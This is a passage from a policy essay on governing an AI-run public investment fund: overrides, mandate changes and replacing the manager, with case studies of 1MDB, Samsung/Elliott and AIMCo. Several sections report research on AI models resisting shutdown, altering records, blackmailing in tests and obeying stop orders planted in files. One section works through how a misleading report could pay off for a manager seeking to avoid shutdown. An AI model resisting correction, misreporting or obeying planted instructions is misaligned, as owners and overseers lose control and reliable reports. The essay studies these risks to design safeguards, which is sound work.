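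A board appointment is the easiest of these to reverse, because a majority shareholder can generally remove a director at a new meeting, although whatever the director approved in the meantime usually stands. Shareholders can reverse a vote on dividend policy the following year, but they can't practically undo a vote for a merger once the companies have combined. New capital is the hardest to recover. If Company A sells $3 billion of new shares to the fund and spends the money on a factory, the fund can't return the shares for cash and can only look for a buyer among the investors who own the other 20% of the market. A sensible statute would therefore allow longer holds on mergers and new capital than on trades or board elections.

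When the owner blocks a sale, the fund keeps its shares, but blocking a shareholder vote has the same effect as abstaining. In a company where the fund owns 80%, investors with little more than 10% could then carry the motion. The mandate needs to state in advance how the fund votes after a veto, for example by following a voting policy that it published before the dispute.

### What an AI manager learns from an override

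Overriding one trade can also change later ones. Suppose the owner blocks the sale of Company A and then the sale of two other large employers. A manager that learns from results may stop proposing such sales because they never go through. The fund would then avoid selling large employers, though nobody wrote or approved such a rule. Nobody has observed this in a public fund, and the relevant research consists of theory and experiments with simple simulated agents.

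Much of that theory concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong defined safe interruptibility. As *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates it, a system has this property if, despite interruptions, it still learns the behaviour that would be best if it were never interrupted again. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes the aim as a system that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions.

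Whether a learning method has the property depends on how it values the first step of a plan. Suppose that starting to sell Company A costs $2 million and finishing the sale gains $10 million. Q-learning assumes that the best available second step will follow, so it values the first step at $8 million however often the owner blocks the second. Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the step that actually followed. If the owner blocks nine sales out of ten and a blocked sale gains nothing, Sarsa values the first step at 0.1 × $10 million − $2 million, or minus $1 million, and the system learns not to start.

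*AI Safety Gridworlds* accordingly counts Q-learning as safely interruptible, but not Sarsa or policy-gradient methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly towards whatever earned more reward. A simple modification sometimes fixes these methods. Even Q-learning meets the definition only if the system explores enough and the owner doesn't interrupt it every time, because a manager that never completes a sale can't learn what a sale is worth.

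These results are only partly reassuring for a fund that uses a language model. Developers commonly train such models with policy-gradient methods, and a deployed model may also learn without any training, by reading its own notes. A note that the owner blocked the sale of Company A for the third time could change the model's next proposal, and the 2016 definition wasn't written with that in mind. Engineers could reduce the effect by scoring the manager on a simulation of its own proposal instead of on what the fund earned after the override, and by keeping past overrides out of its notes.

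An owner may want the AI manager to learn from a correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. The robot aims to serve the person's interests but is uncertain what they are. A fully rational person blocks only actions that would harm her, so the robot learns about her interests from her decision. With such a person, the robot never does worse by waiting for her answer, and it does strictly better if it thinks the action might be either good or bad for her.

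In the earlier example of 100 questioned trades, 90 gained $60 million each and 10 lost $100 million each. If the AI manager acts without waiting, the average gain across all 100 is $44 million. If it waits for an owner who never makes a mistake, the owner blocks the 10 losing trades and the average rises to $54 million. If the owner judges only four out of five trades of each kind correctly, the average falls to $41.2 million. An AI manager with no aim except the fund's returns would then do better by avoiding the owner.

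Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also show that a robot that is certain about the person's interests defers only if the person is perfectly rational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. Similarly, an AI fund manager may become less willing to accept an override as it becomes more confident and as its owner makes more mistakes. The outside program that checks orders against the mandate's hard limits should therefore enforce overrides too.

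The game also assumes that the robot serves the interests of the person at the switch. A minister who blocks a sale of Company A's shares to please its chairman breaks that assumption. An AI manager that treated her order as evidence would infer that the fund's beneficiaries value Company A more highly than it had thought, and it might buy more of the shares. One remedy is to separate the order from its reason. If the minister reports a fault, such as accounts from the wrong company, engineers correct the data and the AI manager learns from the correction. If she gives any other reason, the AI manager receives only the limit on that trade.

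### When the person who gains has a name

A change of benchmark affects thousands of companies, but an override affects only one, so that company's owners and executives know what the override is worth to them and whom to lobby for it. In Malaysia and South Korea, heads of government or their offices became involved in individual decisions by public funds, and courts were still handling the resulting cases in 2026.

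Malaysia's state fund 1MDB began in 2009 as the Terengganu Investment Authority. Malay Mail (2015) reported that clause 75 of its founding agreement left investment decisions to the board, while clause 117 required the prime minister's written approval for any of its deals, including investments. The fund's former chief executive, Shahrol Azral Ibrahim Halmi, defended clause 117 as a safeguard. According to Malaysiakini's *Ex-CEO*, he told a parliamentary committee that it was added after the government had guaranteed a 5 billion ringgit bond. The guarantee gave the government good reason to want a veto over how the fund used the money.

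In practice, the clause seems to have removed checks. The finance ministry owned the fund but had almost no oversight of it, The Edge Markets reported, because decisions went straight to the cabinet or the prime minister. Shahrol cited the clause as one reason he could act without the board's approval. Requiring the prime minister's approval protects a fund only if the board's approval is still required too. An AI manager would make this flaw worse, because if its instructions treated the prime minister's approval as sufficient, it would skip the board every time without unease.

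In 2016 the parliamentary committee criticised 1MDB's board and managers but did not implicate the prime minister, Najib Razak, according to a Reuters report in Fortune, *Malaysia Parliament Group Slams State Fund Board for 1MDB Scandal* (2016). On 26 December 2025 the High Court convicted him of all 25 charges of abuse of power and money laundering. The authorities estimate that at least $4.5 billion went to offshore accounts and shell companies, according to Dawn's *Former Malaysian PM Najib Razak convicted in 1MDB graft trial*. In the full judgment, released in June 2026, the judge found that $681 million in Najib's bank account came from the fund and that four letters describing it as a Saudi gift were forgeries (Malay Mail's *‘Not chicken feed’* (2026)).

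Najib was sentenced to 15 years in prison and fined RM11.4 billion. He is appealing and has won more time to file his petition, according to The Straits Times' *Najib gets 90-day extension to file petition of appeal in 1MDB case*.

A civil ruling in March 2026 is closer to the running example. A public pension fund had lent RM4 billion to SRC International, a former 1MDB unit. The judge found that Najib had obtained the loan by intervening directly with the pension fund's leaders and "overriding prudent lending limits", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian court orders ex-PM Najib to pay $1.68b to former 1MDB unit*. The judge also found that Najib had used an adviser's post with constitutional powers to direct SRC's investment strategy. Najib's lawyer said he would appeal, and the judge suspended the payment he had ordered in the meantime.

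The South Korean case was about a vote by the National Pension Service, a large shareholder in Samsung C&T. In 2015 the service voted for Samsung C&T to merge with Cheil Industries, another company in the Samsung group. Elliott, an American hedge fund with a minority stake, claimed that the government had arranged the vote and that the merger had lost the fund money. In 2018 Elliott began arbitration against South Korea, seeking $770 million.

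An international tribunal ruled for Elliott in 2023. Elliott says the tribunal found that the president's office and the health ministry had directed the pension fund's decision. South Korea challenged the ruling in London, where a court sent part of it back to the tribunal in February 2026. The court accepted that the pension fund is legally separate from the state, according to KBS World's *Corea gana impugnación de arbitraje sobre disputa inversor-Estado con Elliott*. On 30 September the tribunal again found against South Korea. Elliott Investment Management's *Arbitral tribunal orders South Korea to pay 113 million dollars* (2026) says the tribunal concluded that the pension fund would have voted against the merger without the intervention.

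South Korea was ordered to pay Elliott $48.49 million in damages (*S. Korea ordered to pay nearly $50 mil. to Elliott*, The Korea Times, 2026), and interest and costs brought the total to about $113 million. The country's justice ministry announced on 28 October that it would stop contesting the award (*Korea accepts int'l arbitration in favor of Elliott in Samsung merger case*, The Korea Times, 2026).

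The merger still stands eleven years after the vote. The pension fund's legal separation from the state didn't keep officials away from its vote, or protect the state from paying a foreign investor that could sue under a trade treaty. Elliott argues that the fund's members were harmed too, while the Lee family, which controls Samsung, became richer. Elliott has an obvious interest in saying so, but its account does identify the people with the most at stake in the vote.

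### Limiting what an override can do

One safeguard is to let the holder of the override choose only between the manager's decision and a preset default. Sakurai, Ogawa and colleagues (2026) built this restriction into an investment system in *Dynamic Objective Selection with Safeguards and LLM Oversight for Financial Decision-Making*. At each decision date, the system picks one of three objectives: higher returns, smaller losses, or a balance of return and risk. It defaults to smaller losses when confidence in its choice is low. An optional language-model overseer can only accept the choice or replace it with that default.

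In a test on 61 past dates, the system chose an objective that was close to the best of the three about 56% of the time, compared with 52% for always aiming at smaller losses. It scored about 52% without the fallback, and about the same when it fell back too readily. Sakurai and colleagues did not test the overseer, and their system switches objectives, not trades. A fund could borrow the design, but the paper gives no evidence that it would restrain a minister.

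How much protection the design gives depends on the default. If the default is to keep the present holding, the minister gets what she wants, because the fund stops selling Company A. If the default is Company A's weight in a global index, say 0.1%, her override would make the fund sell another $28 billion of the shares, so she would not use it. The default could also be a freeze of 20 trading days, after which the AI manager's plan resumes unless the board has found a fault. She could then delay $600 million of sales by a month.

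All three defaults keep the holder from doing something worse, such as making the fund buy $5 billion of new shares to rescue Company A, because none of them includes that purchase. But a freeze can do lasting harm when timing matters, for example if Company A were about to go bankrupt, so the holder should still have to name the fault before using it.

A public log of overrides makes abuse easier to detect if it covers informal requests as well as signed orders. In 2015 1MDB's then chief executive, Arul Kanda Kandasamy, told Malay Mail (2015) that anyone could have read clause 117 at the companies registry. The public could therefore learn that the power existed but not how anyone used it. Even a list of formal uses might have been empty. *1MDB-Tanore trial* (Idris 2020) reports that Najib's lawyer pointed out in court that Shahrol had once told the parliamentary committee that nobody ever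 invoked the clause. The claim served the defence, but it is plausible, since managers who know that one man can refuse any deal may simply ask him what he wants. The log should therefore include requests and phone calls about single investments, and someone other than the holder of the override, such as the national auditor, should keep it.

An AI manager would make such a log easier to check. If the fund stores each proposal before anyone can object to it, an auditor can compare the proposals with the trades and votes that followed. Any difference missing from the log is an unrecorded override. In the Samsung case, the tribunal had to decide what the pension fund would have done without the government, and Elliott and South Korea fought over the case for eight years. With an AI manager, an auditor could look up the stored proposal or run the system again on the same data. Neither check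 would catch someone who had changed the system's instructions beforehand, so the log must record those changes too.

The owner may still have a legitimate reason to invest in one company, such as preventing a bank's collapse. It can do this openly through a separate account for directed investments, which it controls and reports apart from the rest of the fund. Ireland kept the bank investments that its government ordered between 2009 and 2011 in a separate portfolio of its national pension reserve fund. Without separate reporting, a bad rescue can be hard to see in a large fund's overall return. If the illustrative fund spends $3 billion on a rescue and loses half of it, the whole fund's return falls by only 0.15 percentage points, but a separate account shows a loss of 50%.

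South Korea went further in 2026 and created a new company, the Korea–U.S. Strategic Investment Corporation, to manage the $350 billion of projects it has promised to support in the United States. According to IFSWF's *State Capital, Strategic Mandates, and the Santiago Principles* (2026), the finance ministry said that using the existing sovereign fund would have required compliance with the Santiago Principles, which might not suit such investments. The arrangement keeps directed projects out of the main fund. It may also reduce scrutiny of them, because the new fund may fall outside parliament's regular budget review, and lawmakers have disagreed over whether parliament should approve projects in advance. IFSWF replies that the principles govern how a fund is run, not what it buys, and that several of its members already pursue strategic aims under them. IFSWF would be expected to defend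 the principles because it is their guardian, but a separate account with weaker rules does seem likely to attract the investments that most need checking.

A directed account could also settle the dispute over Company A. If the minister wants the state to keep the shares, parliament could give the account $2.1 billion to buy them from the fund at the market price over the following 70 trading days. The fund's beneficiaries would receive the money, the sale would not push down the share price, and the cost of protecting the company would appear in the state budget. The owner would also have to decide whether the AI manager can see what the account holds. If the manager counts those shares as part of the fund's exposure, it may sell another $2.1 billion of Company A from the main portfolio, which would undo the minister's purchase without breaking any rule.

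## Replacing the manager

An override stops only one sale, so if the AI manager keeps misjudging large holdings after the owner has corrected its mandate, somebody will have to override it every week. The last step of the intervention ladder is to replace the manager, which can mean anything from switching the system off for a few days to dismissing the board that chose it.

### What the owner can replace

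| Action | What changes | Fault it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the AI manager | The system can place no orders for a time | One that nobody has explained yet |
| Return to an earlier version | The model, code or instructions go back to the last state that worked | One that began with an update |
| Change the model | The same supplier provides a different model | A habit that new instructions don't cure |
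| Change the supplier | Another company provides the system | A supplier that hid a problem or gains from the fund's choices |
| Dismiss the board | Other people choose and oversee the system | A board that ignored faults or took part in them |

The owner can dismiss the board, and the board makes the other decisions, including whether to suspend the AI manager. Suspension is quick, but it can also stop a sale in progress. If the board suspended the manager on day 30 of the Company A sale, the unsold $2.1 billion of shares would stay in the fund. A minister who wants to stop the sale but has no veto therefore has a reason to ask for a suspension over an unrelated fault in bond trading. The law should limit a suspension to the part of the portfolio where the fault appeared and make it expire after, say, 20 trading days.

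Restoring an earlier version of the AI system can accidentally restore an earlier mandate. If parliament adopted a 25% ownership cap in March and engineers later restore the full February system, the cap disappears. The fund should store the mandate separately from the system.

Dismissing the board changes no trades by itself. The next morning, the AI manager would sell another $30 million of Company A.

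### Why returns can't be the trigger

Poor returns are the usual complaint against a fund manager, but it takes a very long time to tell bad decisions from bad luck. Suppose the AI manager beats its benchmark by 0.5% a year on average, and this excess return has a yearly volatility of 1%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an information ratio of 0.5, which is respectable for a large fund. Over T years, the uncertainty in the average shrinks to 1%/√T. The t-statistic, which is the average divided by its uncertainty, is therefore expected to be

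t = 0.5 × √T.

Statisticians commonly want a t-statistic of about 2 before they treat a result as more than luck. The expected t-statistic reaches 2 after (2/0.5)² = 16 years. Even then, the measured t-statistic would be below 2 about half the time.

A manager with this much skill still trails the benchmark in about 31% of single years and 19% of three-year periods. A board that replaced every manager who trailed the benchmark over three years would dismiss a skilled one about one time in five and keep one with no skill half the time. An AI manager is unlikely to stay the same for 16 years, and a new model starts with no record.

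Whether a manager appears to have beaten its benchmark can depend on the period chosen. In November 2024 the government of Alberta, Canada, dismissed the board of the Alberta Investment Management Corporation (AIMCo), which invested about C$169 billion for public pensions and other clients. According to Global News' *Alberta government fires AIMCo board citing rising costs, poor performance* (2024), the finance minister cited a consistent failure to meet benchmarks. But Waitzer and Ambachtsheer (2024), in *Alberta Pensioners Deserve Better Answers About AIMCo Purge*, pointed out that AIMCo had earned 5.8% a year from 2021 to 2023, against a benchmark of 3.6%.

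A lead of 2.2% a year over three years reaches a t-statistic of 2 only if the lead's yearly volatility is below about 1.9%. Under the new board, AIMCo underperformed its benchmark by 2.7% in 2025. AIMCo's *Alberta Investment Management Corporation Delivers 7.6% Investment Return in 2025* (2026) attributes the shortfall largely to a hard year for private markets and to benchmarks linked to public markets. These figures are not good evidence about either board.

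### Conduct as the trigger

An AI manager's conduct provides evidence much faster than its returns do. Suppose the manager proposes 1,000 trades a day, or 20,000 in a month of 20 trading days, and the outside program that checks orders normally refuses 20 of them for breaking a hard limit. If the program refuses 40 this month, something has probably changed, because chance alone would usually move the count by only four or five.

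A statute could name breached constraints, false reports and resistance to amendment as grounds for replacement. Each needs a careful definition.

A breach should count toward replacing the AI manager only if the manager's own decisions caused it. If a stake passes 25% because the company bought back its shares, the manager didn't cause the breach. Breaches of a new limit shouldn't count until the time allowed for adjustment has passed. Otherwise, ministers could cause a breach by setting a limit that the fund already exceeds.

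An auditor can find false reports by comparing what the AI manager reported with the records of the bank that holds the fund's shares. A wrong figure may be an honest mistake, but a report that conceals a trade is enough reason to replace the manager. In simulated deployments, researchers at Anthropic have seen AI agents alter records, hide a code change and mislabel a transcript. The fund's main records should therefore be kept where the AI manager can't edit them.

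Resistance to amendment means ignoring a new rule, trading after a stop order, or misleading staff so that they drop a change. An open objection shouldn't count as resistance, because the owner needs to know if, for example, a new limit will cost $500 million, even if it adopts the limit anyway.

### Would an AI manager resist?

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. They argue that an agent built to maximise a goal would by default resist correction, because it would judge any change by its current goal.

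In the earlier example, doubling the penalty on hard-to-sell holdings cut the best size for the AI manager's holding in Company A from $30 billion to $15 billion. Under the old objective, the smaller holding scores $22.5 million a year less. A manager that cared only about its old score would have that much to gain by preventing the change, even if it knew the owner had always wanted the stronger penalty.

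The board could reward an AI manager for shutting down, but the right size for the reward is hard to set. Suppose the manager expects a score of 90 if it keeps running, and there is a 50% chance that the board will shut it down. A misleading report would reduce that chance to 20%, but would lower the manager's score by 5 points if it stays in operation. If the reward for shutdown is below about 77, the manager expects a higher score from sending the report. A reward above about 93 creates a different problem, because the manager would then expect to gain from misconduct that raises the chance of shutdown to 80%, even with the same 5-point loss if it stays in operation.

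Soares and colleagues prove that both problems arise in general. In their simplest model, setting the reward equal to the best score available without a shutdown removes both incentives. But they found no design that met all their conditions. One condition is that any agents the system creates must also obey shutdown commands. This matters for a fund managed by dozens of agents, since stopping one may leave the others trading.

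Today's language models don't clearly maximise a single score, so tests are a better guide to their behaviour. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An explicit instruction to comply cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

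When researchers at DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, the models stopped resisting. They also stopped when told that a more capable system would replace them. Thorstad concludes that such tests offer little support for fears of a catastrophe. A fund's concerns are smaller, but it can still apply these results by plainly stating both the order and the reason for it.

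In Anthropic's 2025 tests of "agentic misalignment", some models blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score. These scores may make the models look better behaved than they are, because Anthropic's report on Haiku 4.5, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, said that the model often recognised the scenarios as tests.

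A larger study, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), tested whether seven recent models obey plain stop orders. It ran 63,000 tests, inserting a message to stop into records of coding and other computer tasks. The models could check a digital signature to see whether the message came from their operator. Across three sets of tasks, they failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of cases. The worst result was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one set. Some models kept working even after confirming that the order was genuine, and one reason they gave was that the task was nearly finished. An AI manager on day 95 of a 100-day sale could reason the same way, although nobody has tested that.

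On one set of tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5 always complied when it could check the stop order's signature, but it failed to stop in 23% of cases when it couldn't. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop orders in files that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, and Fable 5 obeyed one. Without signatures, a friend of Company A's chairman might halt the sale by planting a stop order in a press release.

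In both sets of benchmark tasks, most of the models that failed to comply just issued the next command instead of refusing. A board should therefore watch the orders that reach the market, not the AI manager's replies, and should be able to cut off the manager's trading access without its help.

A signature shows who sent an order but not whether the sender has a proper reason. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows anybody's instructions. It describes designing agents that accept correction but resist misuse as an unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, protection against misuse has to depend on who holds the signing keys. If the board and the national auditor each hold one and a lasting stop needs both, the minister can't end the sale alone.

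### The handover

Once the board has decided to replace the AI manager, it can proceed in five steps.

1. Freeze new orders. The board withdraws the AI manager's trading access at the fund's brokers and cancels unfilled orders. It has to do the same for every tool or agent that has access of its own.
2. Keep the positions. The fund sells nothing merely because its manager has changed. A conventional program reinvests dividends, renews expiring currency contracts and votes according to the published policy.
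3. Move access and records. The auditor copies the logs, proposals and unfinished plans before anyone can edit them. The successor then receives the data feeds and the history it needs.
4. Run the successor in parallel. For perhaps 60 trading days it proposes trades on live data, but the fund doesn't carry them out.
5. Switch. The successor takes over one part of the portfolio at a time, beginning with the shares that are easiest to trade.

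If the board simply prefers a better model, the old manager can keep trading during the parallel run, and the freeze need last only a day. If the board is removing the old manager for false reports, the conventional program has to manage the fund during that period. This would stop the sale of Company A for 60 trading days and postpone $1.8 billion of sales by about three months. The board should disclose this delay when it orders the freeze, because some people will welcome it for their own reasons.

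The old manager's notes may pass on a gradual drift from the mandate or lessons that it drew from past overrides. The successor should therefore get facts, such as which trades are unfinished, and form its own view of Company A.

The parallel run should test whether the successor respects the limits, reports its trades accurately and stops when told, because sixty days of hypothetical returns cannot establish its skill. The board should send it at least one unannounced stop order and one unannounced change of mandate.

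### What the switch costs

If the successor wants to invest 10% of the $1 trillion fund differently, the fund has to move $100 billion. If selling and buying cost 0.2% in total, the switch costs $200 million, or 0.02% of the fund's value. The cost of trading is therefore a weak reason to keep an AI manager that files false reports.

The assumed 0.2% suits large, heavily traded shares. If the $100 billion included the whole stake in Company A, selling that stake alone would cost roughly $4 billion under the square-root rule, though nobody has tested the rule at that size. The board should therefore ask which holdings the successor would change before asking how many.

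Part of the 10% may also be noise, because a language model's answers vary between runs. If two runs of the same successor differ by 4% of the fund, a substantial part of the planned trading reflects no disagreement with the old manager. Telling the successor to start from the existing portfolio and count trading costs would avoid much of this unnecessary trading.

### When the supplier makes the decision

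A fund that rents its model can lose it because the supplier ends access. Suppliers routinely retire old models, usually with months of notice, but a customer can lose access faster. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the direct access to its Claude models that Windsurf, a maker of AI coding software, had been using. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice. The press had reported that Anthropic's competitor OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf.

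Five days' notice isn't enough for a 60-day parallel run. The contract should guarantee at least six months' notice, and the fund should keep a tested substitute from another supplier. The substitute could run alongside the main system all year, which would also give auditors something to compare strange trades against. But two suppliers in the same foreign country may not be independent enough, because its government might be able to put pressure on the fund's owner by ordering both to cut off the fund.

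The fund could avoid this by running a model whose parameters anyone can download, since no supplier can withdraw a copy that the fund already has. Qwen 3.8 27B is such a model, but in the tests by Biyani and colleagues it failed to stop more often than any other model. Protecting the fund against its supplier may therefore weaken the board's control, at least with that model.

### Who chooses the successor

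A minister who can't order the fund to keep its stake in Company A may still influence the choice of the next manager. If each candidate system has an independent 20% chance of being one that would keep the whole stake, the chance that at least one would is 67% with five candidates and 89% with ten. An official who runs them all on the current portfolio can find one that would keep the stake and recommend it on other grounds, such as the quality of its reporting.

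To prevent this, the board should settle the selection criteria before it invites suppliers, and test the candidates on an invented portfolio so that nobody choosing between them knows what each would do with Company A.

The choice of tests can also favour a supplier. In the stop-order study, Qwen failed to comply in 0.9% of cases on one set of tasks and 11.7% on another, so using only the first set would favour its supplier. Results can also differ widely between suppliers. *From 8B to Frontier* reports tests of 22 models in simulated scenarios of blackmail, espionage and murder. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study misbehaved in at most 1% of cases, but DeepSeek V3.2 chose murder every time. An outside body should pick the tests and keep some of them secret until the day they are run.

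An official can also influence the new manager less visibly, through its training. If the official supplies 200 training examples in which the fund kept its shares in big domestic employers, the model may learn a preference for such companies that appears in no mandate. The auditor can test for this by giving the candidate pairs of invented companies that differ only in their number of domestic workers. If the candidate consistently prefers the larger employer, someone has to explain why.

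### Alberta and the power to appoint

Whoever appoints the board can influence all these choices. AIMCo had human managers, but the legal position would be the same with an AI manager.

On 7 November 2024 Alberta's finance minister, Nate Horner, dismissed AIMCo's board, chief executive and three other executives, and temporarily made himself the sole director. He cited the missed benchmarks, a 96% rise in fees to outside managers and a 71% rise in wage and benefit costs, both between 2019 and 2023. The next day the government installed a senior civil servant, Ray Gilmour, as interim chief executive, according to Investment Executive's *Deputy minister appointed interim CEO of AIMCo after Alberta government fires board*. Less than two weeks later it appointed a new board chaired by Stephen Harper, a former Conservative prime minister of Canada, and gave the province's deputy finance minister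 a permanent seat. Fraser Institute's *Alberta government's AIMCo shakeup* warned that this could lead to more government control of the assets.

Like Horner, ATRF (2024), which runs the teachers' pension plans, was concerned about costs, and said that it had raised the issue with both AIMCo and the government. But Waitzer and Ambachtsheer put AIMCo's costs at 0.66% of assets, between 0.54% at British Columbia's equivalent and 0.81% at Ontario's. They asked whether the government had found fraud or serious conflicts of interest, and recalled that the premier, Danielle Smith, had talked of directing pension funds to invest more in oil. The dismissal proves that the government could take control of AIMCo, but not that anyone has since ordered an investment.

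The law had always allowed this. The *Alberta Investment Management Corporation Amendment Act, 2020*, a bill introduced in the Legislative Assembly of Alberta, reproduces the provisions in force at the time. The cabinet appointed every director, and a committee of ministers could issue directives that AIMCo had to follow. The section granting that power made no exception for single investments. AIMCo's independence was therefore largely a matter of custom. AIMCo claimed "complete operational independence" in the 2023 edition of its *Governance & Board of Directors*, but left those words out of the next edition, the first after the dismissal.

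The 2020 bill would have let four public pension plans each appoint and remove one director. It would also have replaced the open power to issue directives with a general statement of investment policy. The cabinet still appoints all the directors, according to AIMCo (2026). Clients depend heavily on the board if they can't leave or sue. The teachers' fund can't take its money elsewhere, because provincial law requires it to use AIMCo. The government has proposed shielding AIMCo from claims of at least C$1.3 billion that some pension clients are making over its 2020 losses, according to Castanet's *Alberta to insulate AIMCo from liability, companies from greenwashing allegations*.

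The board of Canada's national pension fund has much stronger protection. Under section 10 of the Government of Canada's *Canada Pension Plan Investment Board Act* (2014), the federal cabinet may remove a director only for cause. Terms last up to three years, and as far as possible no more than half of them end in the same year. The minister must consult the provinces before recommending a director, and legislators and government employees can't serve. Under these rules, Horner couldn't have dismissed the whole board without cause, made himself its only director or given his deputy a seat.

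Long terms offer little protection unless a rule also limits removal. In September 2026, the cabinet gave Harper another year as chair, starting in November 2027 (Government of Alberta, *Orders in Council*, 2026). A later government with the same powers as Horner's could still dismiss him.

An AI manager would make a captured board more dangerous. AIMCo had 600 employees, and many of them would notice if a new board began to choose investments for political reasons. At an AI-run fund, a new board could replace the manager in its first week, with few people there to object. The law could require a new board to wait six months before changing the model or the supplier, unless the AI manager had broken a limit, filed a false report or resisted an amendment. The law could also define cause for dismissing directors in a similar way, to include ignoring a recorded breach or approving a report they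 knew was false.

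## Choosing between the powers and checking for abuse

An owner who thinks the AI manager has made a mistake needs to know what kind of mistake it is before choosing a power. One bad trade calls for an override, a fault affecting a whole class of trades calls for a general correction, and a manager the board can't trust calls for a replacement. Any of these faults could lead to the same $3 billion sale of Company A, so an outside observer may not be able to tell from the sale alone which one caused it.

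### Finding the fault

Banks face a similar choice with ordinary statistical models. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other American regulators in April 2026, a model that no longer performs as expected may need "overlays, adjustment, or redevelopment". An overlay is a manual correction to a model's output, so the three responses roughly match an override, a mandate change and a replacement. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it is only an analogy for a fund run by an AI.

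Suppose the minister says that the AI manager counted one of Company A's debts twice. Engineers can correct the figure and run the decision again several times. If the AI manager no longer decides to sell, the error caused the trade and an override is justified. If it still decides to sell, the error made no difference.

An auditor then checks other trades for the same error. If 60 other recent trades contain no double-counted debts, the fault probably affects fewer than 5% of trades, because a sample of 60 would catch a fault that common about 95% of the time. If nine of the 60 contain it, stopping the sale of Company A would leave many other bad trades in place. The owner or the board must then correct the software or the mandate, depending on where the fault arose. If the auditor also finds a trade that the AI manager concealed, the board has a reason to replace the manager.

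The tests may also show no fault. In that case the minister simply disagrees with a sound decision, and none of the powers is appropriate. If she still wants the state to keep the shares, she can ask parliament to buy them through a separate account.

Whoever runs these tests must be able to provide what the Federal Reserve calls "effective challenge", which requires expertise, independence and enough standing to get a model changed. Neither the minister's staff, who work for her, nor the supplier's engineers, who built the system, have that independence.

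### Whether the powers form a ladder

The intervention ladder starts with a mandate change because it is the only step the arm's-length principle plainly allows. Comparing the powers by their effects on the illustrative fund gives a different order. The approvals in the table are design choices, and the exclusion figure counts the whole stake before any sale.

| Power | Money moved | Speed | Undoing it | Who must agree | Who gains |
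|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-day hold | $150 million, postponed | Minutes | Ends by itself | One official | Company A |
| Veto on day 30 | $2.1 billion of sales stopped | One day | The sale resumes | The board and the national auditor | Company A |
| Reversal of the whole sale | $3 billion | 100 trading days | The fund must sell again | The board and the national auditor | Company A |
| Exclusion of a class that includes Company A | $30 billion | Months to adopt, four years to carry out | The fund must buy back a large stake | Parliament, or as few as two ministers | Rivals, who are many and hard to name |
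| New manager that invests 10% differently | $100 billion | 60 trading days of trials, then months | The old system can return, but its old holdings cost money to rebuild | Five of nine directors | The supplier, and companies nobody can name in advance |

The arm's-length principle permits the exclusion, which would sell $30 billion of shares, but forbids the reversal, which would buy back only $3 billion. The exclusion would also make the fund's returns differ much more from the benchmark's. Under a law like Australia's, two ministers can sign a mandate that parliament has no power to disallow, so a minister might need only one colleague's signature to order the exclusion.

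The traditional order still has advantages. An exclusion takes effect slowly. At $30 million a day, the fund would have sold only $900 million after six weeks, so a new government could stop the sales at little cost. An exclusion also spreads its benefits over many companies, which makes it a poor way to reward one friend.

But these reasons are separate, and a single ranking hides them. A law could handle them with two tests that apply to every power. Any act that moves more than $10 billion would need a vote in parliament. Any act that puts more than half of the money it moves into one company would need a recorded fault and the agreement of someone independent of the owner. In practice, the hold would come first, to give everyone time to find the fault.

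### How published rules for AI agents compare

Singapore has gone furthest in writing such rules for finance. In July 2026 its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), published SAFR, a framework that puts a checkpoint between an AI agent's decision and its execution. *Taming the Agent* (Majewski, 2026) explains that the checkpoint approves an action, rejects it, sends it to a person, or lets it through but flags it for closer monitoring. The framework covers agents that submit trading orders, according to Fintech News Singapore. It is an industry model, not a regulation, and according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) it doesn't anticipate future regulation. Majewski, however, reads it as a clear sign of where regulators are heading.

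The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) guidelines of 7 October 2026 carry more weight. According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026), an institution that can't bring the risk of a supplier's AI within its limits should consider limiting, suspending or replacing that AI. The guidelines take effect in October 2027, and MAS will consult in 2027 on what else is needed for agentic AI. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, proposed 12 sound practices for AI in June and planned a final version for October, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

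Several research proposals sort decisions by size and reversibility. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026), a bank lets agents carry out small, reversible acts alone, checks intermediate ones afterwards, approves large ones beforehand and bars some entirely. The paper leaves the thresholds to future work. A threshold has to apply to the whole plan rather than to each order. If a fund required approval only for orders above $100 million, nobody would have to approve the sale of Company A, which consists of 100 orders of $30 million each.

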